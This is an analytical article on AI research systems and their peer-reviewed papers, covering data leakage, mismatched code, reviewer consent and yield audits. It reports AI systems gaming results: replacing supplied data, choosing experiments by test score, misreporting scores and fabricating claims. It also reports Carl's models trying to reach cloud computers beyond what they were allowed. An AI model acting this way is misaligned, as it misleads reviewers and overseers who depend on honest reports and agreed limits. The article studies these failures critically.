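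The paper's hypothesis is weak. In an annotated copy of *Compositional Regularization*, a reader signing as "liu" points out that a hidden state that never changed would satisfy the penalty perfectly. Such a network would ignore its input, so it would have no compositional understanding. The same reader thinks arithmetic is a poor testbed, because 3+400 should change the hidden state more than 3+4 does. In their own review, the researchers similarly object that the paper never explains why keeping successive states close together should help.

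### The penalty in the code is a different one

The code applies the penalty to the embeddings instead of the hidden state. An embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a symbol, which the network looks up in a table before the LSTM reads anything. The symbol 3 has the same embedding wherever it appears, but the hidden state after reading a 3 also depends on everything that came before it.

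Lu and colleagues call the paper's description vague and potentially misleading. They note that embeddings are technically a hidden layer, and the code stores them in a variable named "hidden_states", which may explain the confusion. But the paper defines h(t) as "the hidden state at time t" in a section about an LSTM, so a reader from the field would take it to mean the LSTM's memory.

The two penalties do different things. In the code that the researchers print, every expression is a digit, an operator and another digit, so neighbouring symbols are always a digit and an operator, and the penalty pulls the embedding of every digit towards the embedding of every operator. Taken to the limit, this would give every symbol the same embedding, and the network couldn't distinguish 3 from 7 or plus from times, so it's unsurprising that accuracy didn't improve. The network could also reduce the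 penalty by shrinking all its embeddings and compensating with larger weights in the next layer, without any real change in how it works. Either way, the experiment provides very little evidence about the paper's hypothesis, because it never tested a smoother hidden state.

### The test questions were in the training data

The paper wrongly describes its test set as 200 expressions "not seen during training". The system used the same random generator for the training and test sets and never removed duplicates. Lu and colleagues regenerated the data ten times, using addition and multiplication, and found that on average about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set.

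The true overlap between the training and test data is probably higher than 57%. The digits 1 to 9 and two operators allow only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 different expressions, and the training set consists of 1,000 random draws from them. The chance that a particular expression never comes up is (1 − 1/162)^1000, or about 0.2%, so about 99.8% of the test questions should also be in the training data. The 57% figure makes sense if the researchers counted each shared expression only once. A test set of 200 draws contains about 115 different expressions because many repeat, and 115 is about 57% of 200. Even with four operators, which allow 324 expressions, more than 95% of the test questions would have appeared in training.

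Overlap like this usually makes a method look better than it is, but it doesn't make a negative result more reliable here. Penalties of this kind are supposed to make a network fit its training examples a little less closely so that it does better on new ones. If the test contains almost nothing new, the results will show any harm from the looser fit but can't show the benefit. An effective penalty and a useless one could therefore both have produced the pattern in the paper, where accuracy stayed the same or fell as λ went up.

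The overlap also changes what the 84% means. The paper treats the network's mistakes as failures to generalise, but if nearly every test question was in the training data, most of those mistakes were failures to learn sums the network had already seen several times.

The claim about operators has the same problem. In the printed code, raising the "complexity" adds operators to choose from but doesn't make the expressions longer. Each expression appears about 12 times in a training set of 1,000 when there is one operator, but only about three times when there are four. Multiplication also produces much larger answers than addition, and division produces fractions. Any of these differences could lower accuracy, and the paper doesn't separate their effects from the difficulty of combining familiar parts in new ways.

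SCAN and COGS, the benchmarks in the original proposal, would have prevented much of this because their designers keep certain combinations out of the training data. The system generated its own data instead, so it had to separate the training and test sets itself and failed to do so.

### What the reviewers could and couldn't see

The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described the method as penalising "large deviations between subsequent time steps of the hidden state". This matches the paper's description but not the code, so the reviewer gave a good score to an experiment that hadn't taken place. The reviewer had read the paper carefully and reported a confidence of 4 out of 5. The review called the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state interesting and suggested explaining the intuition behind it.

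Reviewers also couldn't confirm the overlap from the PDF, which states that the test expressions were not in the training set. A very suspicious reader might have wondered about this, since the paper's examples use single digits and there aren't many single-digit sums. But the paper doesn't give the range of numbers, and it mentions "nesting", as in 2*(3+4), which would allow far more expressions. The dataset actually contained no nesting. Confirming the overlap required opening the code, which the workshop didn't ask its reviewers to do.

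Other mistakes were visible on the page:

- The paper credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced it in 1997, and Sakana AI calls this an embarrassing error.
- An appendix compares the ordinary LSTM with one that has an attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input. The text says that the two perform similarly. In the graph beside it, the version with attention reaches 100%.
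- One caption says that a graph reaches about 84% accuracy, but the curve stops at about 40%.

Neither of the two published reviews mentions any of these. The most enthusiastic reviewer, who gave the paper a 7, wrote that it tested only one architecture and that it would be interesting to see whether attention helps. The appendix already included tests of attention and of a simpler kind of network. ICBINB allowed reviewers to skip the appendix, so the reviewer wasn't negligent, but apparently didn't notice the most striking number in the paper.

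Lu and colleagues reran the attention experiment. With the digits 1 to 9, the version with attention got 100% and the ordinary LSTM got 85%. With the numbers 10 to 19, the scores dropped to 56% and 0%. They concluded that the original task was too easy for the network with attention. But if they kept the same sample sizes, most of the new test questions would also have been in the training data, and the lower scores would again reflect how hard the sums were to learn.

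The other published review gave the paper a 6. In two short paragraphs, the reviewer praised the paper's fit with the workshop and asked for experiments on other tasks. They reported a confidence of 2, which on this form means it is "quite likely" that they did not understand central parts of the paper. The supplement doesn't include the third review, which also gave a 6, so the only other review anyone can read is from an attentive reviewer who had been misinformed by the paper.

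### The researchers' own verdict

The researchers reviewed the text and code of all three papers themselves. They gave *Compositional Regularization* a 5 out of 10 as a workshop paper, a borderline accept, and a 4 as a conference paper, a borderline reject. The label-noise paper got a 3 and a 2. Lu and colleagues conclude that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met that of the main conference. They advise against taking the scientific content of such papers at face value, and suggest treating them as hints of ideas that people might follow up.

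This verdict is stricter than the first one. In 2025, Sakana AI wrote that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference but that all three might qualify for the workshop. The workshop's reviewers had already rejected two of them.

The researchers deserve credit for publishing all this. Most of what is known about the paper's faults comes from their annotations, and a company with a product to promote could easily have published only the 6.33 score. Even so, their own score for the accepted paper looks generous. They rated its soundness as "good", 3 out of 5, and mentioned the overlap between training and test data in their review of the code but not in their list of the paper's weaknesses. They say the overlap "could affect the reliability of the results", but the paper is only about how networks handle combinations they haven't seen, so the overlap removes the evidence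 for its main conclusion.

### Does it matter that the workshop wanted negative results?

Sakana AI anticipated the criticism that a workshop for failures is an easy target because the system doesn't need an idea that works. It says it chose ICBINB for its breadth, since most workshops stick to one narrow topic and this one accepts papers on almost any practical limitation of deep learning. It also defends negative results in general. Researchers tend to publish what worked, so others waste time repeating what didn't, and a field with no reliable place to publish failures ends up with a distorted record.

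Publishing negative results is generally worthwhile, and plenty of good human scientists would like more venues like this one. But a negative result is only useful if the experiment could have come out positive. If a bug makes a method appear to work, people will often discover it when they try to use the method. Bugs are also one of the most common reasons a method appears to fail, but few people will go back to check. Software that writes its own experiments will produce many failures caused by bugs, and in a paper they look the same as the interesting ones.

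The system tested a different penalty from the one it described, on questions the network had already seen, and got no improvement. That negative result suited the workshop's theme very well, but it showed little about the hypothesis. Lu and colleagues discovered this by checking the code, and the review that the paper passed included no such check.

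## How much of the other accepted papers was the machine's work?

Nobody edited the papers that The AI Scientist's developers sent to their workshop, though people made many choices beforehand. Two other companies, Autoscience Institute (which makes Carl) and Intology (which makes Zochi), announced acceptances in 2025, and their staff also did some of the writing, formatting or arguing with reviewers. That year, the Agents4Science conference required every paper to have an AI as its main author and asked the human co-authors to declare their contributions.

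All three companies claim a first. Autoscience says Carl was the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed academic research. Sakana AI says its paper was the first fully AI-generated one to pass the review that human scientists face, and Intology says Zochi was the first system to pass independently at a top-ranked conference. R&D World (2025) added an editor's note to its article on Sakana AI after learning that Autoscience had announced Carl's acceptances earlier, on 3 March. The claims can all be true because each company defines its achievement differently, mostly in how much people helped and how demanding the venue was.

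### Carl's workshop papers

ICLR 2025 workshops accepted three of the four papers Autoscience submitted. These were in the Tiny Papers track, a very short format meant for newcomers. The amount of human input varied from paper to paper, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026).

Carl reads existing papers, proposes hypotheses, writes and runs code to test them, and writes up the results with figures. According to AI News (2025), Autoscience's staff gave Carl a "continue" or "stop" signal at certain stages, to avoid wasting computing power. They also corrected and formatted the citations, and copied and pasted the output of some newer OpenAI models, which Carl couldn't yet call automatically. For the first paper, they helped write the related-work section and polished the language, but Autoscience says updates to Carl made this unnecessary for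 the later submissions.

Copying text between programs is clerical work, and so is most formatting. Writing the related-work section is different because it involves explaining what earlier researchers found and what the new paper adds, which ICLR asks its reviewers to judge.

A supervisor who stops Carl's unpromising projects is deciding which ones become papers. AI News reports that these stop signals make Carl more efficient without influencing the specifics of the research, which may be true within a single project. But the figure of three acceptances from four submissions leaves out any projects that people stopped earlier, as well as finished papers that nobody submitted. Eliot Cowan, Autoscience's founder, said in April 2025 that the company sometimes produced more papers than its staff could read. If that was already true when it chose the four, they were a small part of Carl's output.

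Before submitting, the staff reviewed every line of Carl's code, reran the experiments and checked that the ideas were new. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and Berkeley also examined the work at a hackathon. These precautions were sensible, but they meant that the reviewers saw only work people had already vetted, so the acceptances are weak evidence of how often Carl gets its experiments right by itself. Such checks can also miss errors. The AI Scientist's developers checked its experiments too, and still submitted a paper whose code tested the wrong penalty.

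### Did Carl's reviewers recommend rejection?

Sakana AI disputes how much Carl's acceptances mean. In a footnote to its announcement, it describes another group that submitted "partially AI-generated" papers to the Tiny Papers track. It doesn't name the group, but the details match Autoscience. Sakana AI writes that the reviewers on average recommended rejecting these papers, and that the organisers accepted them anyway because the track aims to be inclusive.

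Sakana AI's statement calls for some caution because the company is a competitor with its own claim to be first. However, it attributes the statement to the other group's technical report and links to published reviews of two of the papers, which it would be unlikely to do if they contradicted it. The press accounts based on Autoscience's own statements give an acceptance rate but no scores. Sakana AI may be less fair about the human help with related work and language, which it describes as if it applied to all the papers. Autoscience says it applied only to the first.

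If the footnote is right about the scores, the AI Scientist's paper earned good scores but never received a final decision, while Carl's papers received final acceptances despite poor scores. Both companies can say that their papers "passed peer review", but on different grounds.

*Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper* (Buntz, 2025) summarises Autoscience's own comparison of Carl with Sakana AI's system. Three of Carl's four submissions were accepted, against one of Sakana AI's three. Carl's papers also went through a meta-review, and were submitted to standard workshops rather than one devoted to negative results.

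The systems' workshop acceptance rates are very weak evidence of quality, because average papers could plausibly have produced the same results. Sakana AI puts the usual acceptance rate at such workshops at 60–70%. At that rate, four average papers would have a 48–65% chance of at least three acceptances, and three would have a 22–35% chance of no more than one. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a workshop that accepts 70%.

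### Carl's full-length paper

Carl's strongest result came later that spring, when an ICLR workshop accepted a full-length paper, *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*. An improved version of Carl developed it from an idea in the earlier submissions. The paper examines how soon a language model's internal state shows that the model will refuse a request. Carl applied a probe, a simple statistical classifier that uses the model's internal numbers at the start of its reply. The probe predicted refusals with 93.1% accuracy.

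That figure is hard to interpret by itself. If the model refused nine out of ten requests in the test, a classifier that always predicted a refusal would be right 90% of the time.

Autoscience says that people made only minor edits to this paper, limited to citations and formatting. If so, the machine did more of the work on this paper than on Carl's first one, and the format was more demanding. But the claim covers only edits to the text, and Buntz's report doesn't give the review scores, the number of attempts, or whether staff again decided which projects should continue. Cowan told Buntz that humans were still better at long-term planning, and that Autoscience had blocked Carl from collecting new data or connecting to cloud computers, which its models often try to do.

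### Zochi's workshop papers

Intology's first acceptances were also at ICLR 2025 workshops. *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-Tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) appeared at the SCOPE workshop and presents a method called CS-ReFT. Training a language model further on one skill can make it worse at another. CS-ReFT confines the changes for each skill to a separate part of the model's internal representation, and a small additional component combines them as needed.

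The paper tests CS-ReFT on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges which of two answers is better. With CS-ReFT, a small version of Meta's Llama 2 won 93.94% of its comparisons, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo won 86.30%. The method trains 0.0098% as many parameters as the model contains. Unlike *Compositional Regularization*, the paper reports a positive result, which others could check by using the method.

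The forum post *AI-authored papers* reports second-hand that the reviewers scored the paper 7, 6 and 7 and that Zochi produced it within a week. If the scores are right, their average is 6.67, slightly higher than The AI Scientist's 6.33, although they came from a different workshop's reviewers. The post also reports that an ICLR workshop accepted a second Zochi paper, Siege.

The archive entry for CS-ReFT lists two human authors, Andy Zhou and Ron Arel, who created Zochi, and doesn't mention the system. This follows Intology's policy that humans should be the authors, because they are responsible for the work, and that AI systems belong in the acknowledgements. The policy is reasonable, but it means the author list doesn't show that a machine did most of the research.

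### Zochi at the ACL main conference

The ACL paper is the most impressive of the three companies' acceptances because it was accepted for the main conference, which took about one submission in five that year. It grew out of Siege and tests whether language models keep to their refusals. According to Intology, its final meta-review score was 4, which placed it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

Intology says that people gave Zochi only a general research area. Zochi then chose a specific direction, designed the method, wrote the code, ran all the experiments on unmodified standard datasets and wrote the text. People drew the figures, formatted the citations and corrected minor writing errors. They also reviewed the paper several times and verified all the results and code before submitting it. People wrote the reply to the reviews without using Zochi.

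The reply seriously weakens the claim that Zochi passed peer review "independently". At ACL, authors answer the reviewers' criticisms before the area chair writes the meta-review, so the score of 4 came after humans had defended the paper. Such replies can affect the outcome, and average scores at ICLR 2025 rose during the discussion period. The paper might well have been accepted without a reply, but Intology doesn't give the earlier scores. Answering reviewers also takes research skill, because the author has to work out which objections are right and what evidence would settle them. The reply is one of the few points in the process where somebody might discover that Zochi didn't understand its own results.

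Intology's staff checked the paper before submission, and could have fixed or dropped it if they had found a serious error. The company mentions fixing only formatting and writing, which suggests that the code was sound when they examined it. That would be to Zochi's credit. But Intology submitted just one paper, because it considered this one valuable enough and didn't want to overburden reviewers. It doesn't say how many others its staff looked at and passed over.

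Intology also doesn't say whether Zochi or a person decided to return to Siege and expand it for the ACL submission. The project had already succeeded at a workshop, so whoever made that decision had evidence that reviewers liked the idea. Intology says that Zochi improved the design and ran more comprehensive experiments, but not whether the workshop reviewers' comments helped. Human researchers regularly decide which projects to continue, and those decisions can matter as much as the first choice of topic.

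### What outsiders can check about Zochi

*Zochi (Intology)* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI research systems, calls the ACL acceptance the strongest external validation of any system in the catalogue. The entry also notes that Zochi's public code covers an earlier version and that the current version depends on closed components.

Outsiders can therefore read the papers and use the released code to test the methods. They can't rerun the system that wrote the ACL paper to see whether it would produce anything similar from the same general topic. The published code also doesn't show how many projects Zochi started or what people typed while it was working. The ACL reviewers couldn't settle this either, since their job was to judge the paper, not Intology's account of who wrote it. The acceptance is good evidence that the paper is good, but we have to rely on the company's account of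 how the work was divided between Zochi and people.

Sakana AI's first account of the human role was about as brief as Intology's, and its researchers' later records showed much more selection than the first account had. A fuller record from Intology could also show more selection. This is not a reason to think that Intology is being dishonest.

The workshop papers are even harder to assess. Intology doesn't break down the human work on them in its ACL announcement, but it calls the current Zochi a substantial advance over the systems that wrote them and says this version needs people only to prepare the manuscript. The earlier systems may therefore have needed more help.

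### A conference that required AI authors

Many journals and conferences prohibit AI authors, which gives researchers a reason to hide how much they use AI. Agents4Science, an online conference organised by researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI in October 2025, tried to make that use visible. An AI had to be the first author of each paper and contribute substantially to the planning, research and writing. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

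The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each reviewed the remaining 253 on a scale from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who didn't see the AI reviews. The organisers then used both kinds of review to choose 48 papers.

That is 19% of the complete submissions, close to ACL's rate, but the similarity doesn't mean much because the AI reviewers made most of the rejections, eliminating 174 papers that no human expert reviewed. The human experts saw only papers that the AI reviewers had scored highly, and the organisers accepted 61% of those.

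The AI reviewers' scores also differed a great deal, averaging 2.30 for GPT-5 and 4.23 for Gemini. On the papers that a human expert also reviewed, GPT-5's score differed from the expert's by 0.91 on average, and Gemini's by 2.73, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 5. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the paper's human reviewer suspected that the authors either hadn't finished the experiments or had presented only the good results. The AI reviewers did catch some real errors, such as a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. But since no expert reviewed the 174 rejected papers, these comparisons don't show how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected.

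*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) explains that the developers of another system submitted its work to the conference to get feedback from the AI reviewers.

### What the human co-authors declared

Authors had to declare how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. The highest category meant that AI had done at least 95% of a stage. Authors chose this category for all four stages in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers.

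Bianchi and colleagues take this drop as a sign that better work tended to involve more human input. The organisers accepted about 7 of 59 almost entirely AI-made papers, or 12%, compared with about 21% of the others. With so few papers, a difference this large would arise by chance roughly one time in nine. A looser measure shows almost no difference, with AI doing more than half the work at every stage in 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers. The results are consistent with human help improving a paper's chances, but they don't establish that it does.

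People contributed more to the hypotheses and experimental design, and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. Several authors complained that the models lacked creativity, and one wrote that the AI "struggled to generate novel or complex experimental ideas" beyond its templates. Autoscience and Intology describe nearly the reverse, where the machine generates the ideas and people tidy up the manuscript.

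There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these declarations. First, the authors rated themselves, and at a conference that required AI to lead, they had an incentive to play down their own part. Ordinary conferences give authors the opposite incentive. Second, most of these papers didn't come from AI-scientist systems. Only 8 of the 48 accepted papers (16.7%) used a specialised research agent. Most of the others used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, so a person had to take the work from one stage to the next.

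The checking was uneven too. The organisers ran an automated search for every reference, and only about 44% of submissions had none flagged. References were flagged when a web search found no match, so some of them may be real. Still, authors themselves reported that many references were invented or only loosely relevant, and that the models' claims went beyond the evidence. A careful human co-author could have corrected these faults before submitting.

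### New rules and larger numbers in 2026

ICLR's 2026 rules on AI-generated papers have closed the first of Carl's routes into the conference. Such rules depend mostly on submitters being honest. Yanan Sui, the workshop chair, told Scientific American that conferences and journals usually lack reliable tools for detecting AI-written work.

This makes acceptances hard to count. Scientific American's 2026 article names only acceptances by the same three companies. But an author who breaks the rules has good reason to keep quiet, so the announced cases are a minimum. They are also unlikely to be typical, because companies announce acceptances when they have a system to promote.

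Autoscience has moved towards commercial work. Buntz (2026), in *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*, reports that the company's new product, Mira, puts research ideas directly into customers' machine-learning models. The company's system also won a silver medal in a Kaggle competition with 3,300 teams. Cowan said the company finds it very useful to have 100 systems work independently towards the same goal and keep the best results.

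Making many attempts and keeping the best works well in a Kaggle contest, because an automatic score shows which attempt is best. Papers have no such score. If each attempt had a 2% chance of producing an acceptable paper, a hundred independent attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one, but somebody would have to find it among about 98 bad ones. If a company announced only that paper, readers couldn't tell whether its system succeeds 2% of the time or 80%.

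### Did the reviewers consent?

Undark reports that Carl's reviewers did not know an AI system had written the papers. The objection is that reviewers give their time to help other researchers and keep the scientific record sound, and a company that sends them machine-written papers without telling them is using their unpaid work to test its product. Reviewers can't refuse to take part because they don't know about the test.

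Sakana AI treats permission from the people who run the review process as a condition for such experiments, and it got permission for its own. In its announcement of the ACL paper, Intology doesn't mention asking permission or telling the reviewers. According to the forum post, Intology was still discussing with the organisers whether and how to present Zochi's papers after the ICLR workshops had accepted them.

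Autoscience replies that legitimate results belong in the public record wherever they come from, and that work generated purely by AI should be clearly labelled. It withdrew Carl's first papers to give organisers time to write rules, and said it would propose a NeurIPS workshop for research by autonomous systems. Intology argues that people should judge a contribution by its substance, not its source. It also points out that it submitted only one paper to ACL.

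These replies don't really answer the objection. A result can deserve publication even if the reviewers never agreed to assess it, and they had already read the papers by the time Autoscience withdrew them. Submitting only a few papers did keep the harm small, since four very short papers took the reviewers a few hours at most. But the harm would grow quickly if many companies did the same with systems that write more papers than their own staff can read.

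A better argument for secrecy is that it makes the test fairer, because reviewers may mark a paper down if they know a machine wrote it. Sakana AI acknowledges that it is difficult to decide when to disclose. Carl's reviews were better blinded in this respect than The AI Scientist's. But Sakana AI kept most of the benefit by telling reviewers that some papers were AI-generated without saying which, and Autoscience could have asked for the same arrangement.

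### The cases side by side

The table includes The AI Scientist's paper for comparison. The entries on human work come from the developers or, for Agents4Science, from the authors' declarations.

| Work | Venue | Scores | Decision | Human part in ideas and experiments | Human part in the text | Human checks and replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, one paper | ICLR 2025 workshop for negative results | 6, 7, 6 | No formal decision; withdrawn as planned | Gave the topic; filtered ideas and attempts | None, apart from a special writing prompt | Checked code and layout; chose among write-ups |
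| Carl, first papers | ICLR 2025 workshops, Tiny Papers | "Reject" on average, according to Sakana AI | 3 of 4 accepted; withdrawn | Told Carl when to continue or stop | Citations and formatting; related work and language on the first paper | Reviewed all code; reran experiments |
| Carl, full-length paper | ICLR 2025 workshop | None reported | Accepted | None reported | Citations and formatting | None reported |
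| Zochi, CS-ReFT | ICLR 2025 workshop (SCOPE) | 7, 6, 7, according to a forum post | Accepted | No breakdown | No breakdown | No breakdown |
| Zochi, ACL paper | ACL 2025 main conference | Meta-review score of 4 | Accepted | Gave the research area | Figures, citation format, minor corrections | Verified code and results; wrote the reply to reviewers |
| Agents4Science, 48 papers | Its own conference, October 2025 | At least 4 out of 6 on average from AI reviewers | 48 of 253 complete submissions accepted | Varied; larger than in later stages | Varied; smaller than in earlier stages | Varied; authors reported correcting AI errors |

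## How good is the output when nobody picks the best of it?

We can't judge from the accepted papers how often these systems produce good work, because people chose which papers to submit. We would need to know the yield, which is the share of all a system's outputs that meet a stated standard. Measuring it requires running a system many times and judging everything it produces. Several groups have tried this, and some have also examined the code and logs to see what the software did before it wrote the paper.

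In an early outside analysis, Beel and colleagues (2025) examined how Sakana AI's template-based AI Scientist failed. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes their analysis as in-depth but limited to that first system. Later studies tested the template-free version and several of its rivals.

### Four faults in the experiments

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four faults that can make a machine-learning result seem better than it is:

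- Choice of benchmark. A benchmark is a standard test, and a researcher can pick the easy ones.
- Data leakage. Test questions find their way into the training data, as they did in the accepted workshop paper.
- Misuse of metrics. The researcher calculates several measures of success and reports only the flattering one.
- Post-hoc selection. The researcher tries many versions on the test data and reports only the best run.

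The researchers tested the template-free AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system that can turn a topic into a paper. They invented a new task because language models are trained on most of the public internet, so a system might do well on a familiar task from memory. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, which is accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Because the researchers wrote the rules and generated the data, they could change one thing at a time.

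To test how the systems choose benchmarks, the researchers built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty and asked each system to pick four. The datasets had random five-letter names, but the systems could see the best score that earlier methods had supposedly reached on each one, and easier datasets had higher scores. The template-free AI Scientist wrote 1,000 research proposals. In the 350 that named their datasets, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of the five difficulty levels. When the researchers removed the earlier scores, this fell to 18%, about what random picking would give. Agent Laboratory had no preference for easy datasets. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, whatever they were.

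To test for data leakage, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the correct answers in the test set. A method that had learned the rule perfectly could then score only 80% or 70%, so a higher score would suggest that the system had seen the answers. They ran each system 20 times and found no case of a system seeing the answers. But the template-free AI Scientist scored above the limit in five runs, with 100% in three of them, after it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it generated itself. Its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

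In seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs on the same test, its method scored below 54%, little or no better than the 50% that guessing gets.

The metrics test used two equally reasonable measures, one giving more weight to examples with many shapes and the other to examples with many colours. The researchers corrupted the test answers so that one measure would give a worse score than the other, then checked which one each system reported. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the instructions. When the shape measure was listed first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it gave the worse score. The template-free AI Scientist usually reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and used some other measure. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate misuse, but the choices were arbitrary, and a competent researcher would not choose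 a measure that way.

### How keeping the best run inflates a result

The fourth fault was the most serious. Machine-learning researchers usually train on one part of their data, use a second part (the validation set) to choose between versions, and save a third (the test set) for one final measurement.

Suppose a system writes ten versions of a method, each of which would get 80% of answers right in the long run. It tries all ten on a test set of 200 questions, the number in the accepted workshop paper. Luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. Any one version has roughly a 9% chance of scoring 84% or more, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 60%, and the best of the ten will average about 84%. The system can then report a four-point gain over an 80% baseline, although no version is better than the baseline.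 If it had chosen a version on the validation set and run only that one on the test set, that version would have scored about 80% on average.

This calculation assumes that the versions make unrelated mistakes. In practice they tend to miss the same questions, so the inflation is smaller. A bigger test set also reduces it. With 10,000 questions, the best of ten versions would gain only about 0.6 points.

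Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems choose this way. They took 20 projects, each with five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept making the same choices. Each system made 200 choices before the reversal and 200 after.

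| System | Chose the best candidate on training and validation: before | After | Chose the worst candidate: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, template-free | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0% | 49.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

After the reversal, the template-free AI Scientist picked the worst candidate about half the time because that candidate now had the best test score. This should be easy to fix by having the program hide the test scores until the end. Until that is fixed, a larger search gives the system more chances to get a good score by luck as well as more chances to find something good.

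A team at Google found a related problem in complete papers when it audited five systems (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026, *ScientistOne*). The team gave the systems five computer engineering problems, such as cutting the cost of moving data between cloud providers. Each problem came with a fixed scoring program, so the auditors could rerun the submitted code and compare its score with the one in the paper. They left out one problem whose score depends on the speed of the machine. For the template-free AI Scientist, the code reproduced the reported score in only five of 12 papers. In four of the seven failures, the model writing the paper had summaries from every stage of the search and took its number from a different experiment. One paper reported 25.39, a score from an ablation, for a program that scored 22.79. Another reported a lower score than its program had earned, so some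 of the mismatches may have come from confusion about the records.

The Jr. AI Scientist, which researchers at the University of Tokyo built on the template-free version, has a similar risk in its stopping rule. It starts from a published paper and its code, then modifies the method until the new version beats the original, for up to 50 rounds. If the system scores those rounds on the test set, some of the improvements will be due to luck.

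### Can an auditor find the faults?

Luo and colleagues also tested how well an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could spot the four faults. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault, first from the finished paper alone and then with the logs and code too.

| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct from paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
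| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the full logs and code for any AI-generated paper. This result is a good reason to do so, since a paper doesn't show which runs its author left out.

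An accuracy of 74% is still not very good. Even with all the material, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's warnings would be correct. The researchers also had to insert some faults by hand, because leakage and misused metrics were rare in the systems' real output. These artificial faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The researchers didn't test human auditors or a larger model, either of which might have done better.

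### How many papers pass?

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed et al., 2026) comes closer to measuring yield. It tests six systems on the same eight topics, taken from award-winning papers at ICML 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. For each topic, the systems received a description of the paper's hypotheses, experimental design, measures and main findings, adapted to the input each system expects. This should be easier than open-ended research because someone had already found a good question.

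The six systems were meant to produce 48 papers. They failed to produce three, and another eight were under three pages, too short to review. People corrected the formatting and citations of the other 37 without changing the science, then sent them to the automated reviewers of a conference for AI scientists. The reviewers accepted ten, or 21% of the 48. Five of the ten came from Agent Laboratory and none from the template-free AI Scientist.

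Three human experts then reviewed each of the ten accepted papers. They were much harsher than the automated reviewers, and every system's average rating was on the reject side of the scale. The experts found fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations. They knew the papers were AI-generated, which may have made them stricter. They also didn't see the 27 papers that the automated reviewers had rejected, which could include a good one. Most of the systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were old by 2026.

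One of the six, CycleResearcher, runs no experiments and only writes the text of a paper, including any results the paper needs. The human reviewers still liked its papers slightly better than most, and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only a third of their evaluations of them. Some of these papers may not have needed experiments, since two of the eight topics came from position papers, which argue for a view. Even so, it's worrying that a system that runs no experiments did relatively well with experts who were looking for fabrication. CycleResearcher was also the cheapest system, at $0.46 per paper. AI-Researcher, the most expensive of those compared, cost about 38 times as much, and all three experts gave its only accepted paper a "strong reject".

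Meng and colleagues ran their five systems three times on each of the five engineering problems, giving 15 papers per system. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, did the coding and writing in every case. ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer that can search the literature, judged all 75 papers.

| System | Accepted, all papers | Accepted, best of three runs per problem | Scores that reproduced | Invented references | Code matched the described method |
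|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, template-free | 0 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 0 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 1 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 2 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 6 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

As the first two columns show, ScientistOne's acceptance rate was 40% across all its papers and 80% when the researchers kept only the best of three. On one problem, its three papers scored 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Some of the gain from selection is probably luck in the reviewing, just as a student's best score on ten tests tends to overstate their ability.

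The researchers built ScientistOne themselves, so this comparison comes from a competitor. They designed it to pass the kind of checks in their audit, so it's unsurprising that it did. The reviewer, ScholarPeer, may not be independent either, because they credit it to Goyal and colleagues, and Palash Goyal is one of ScientistOne's authors.

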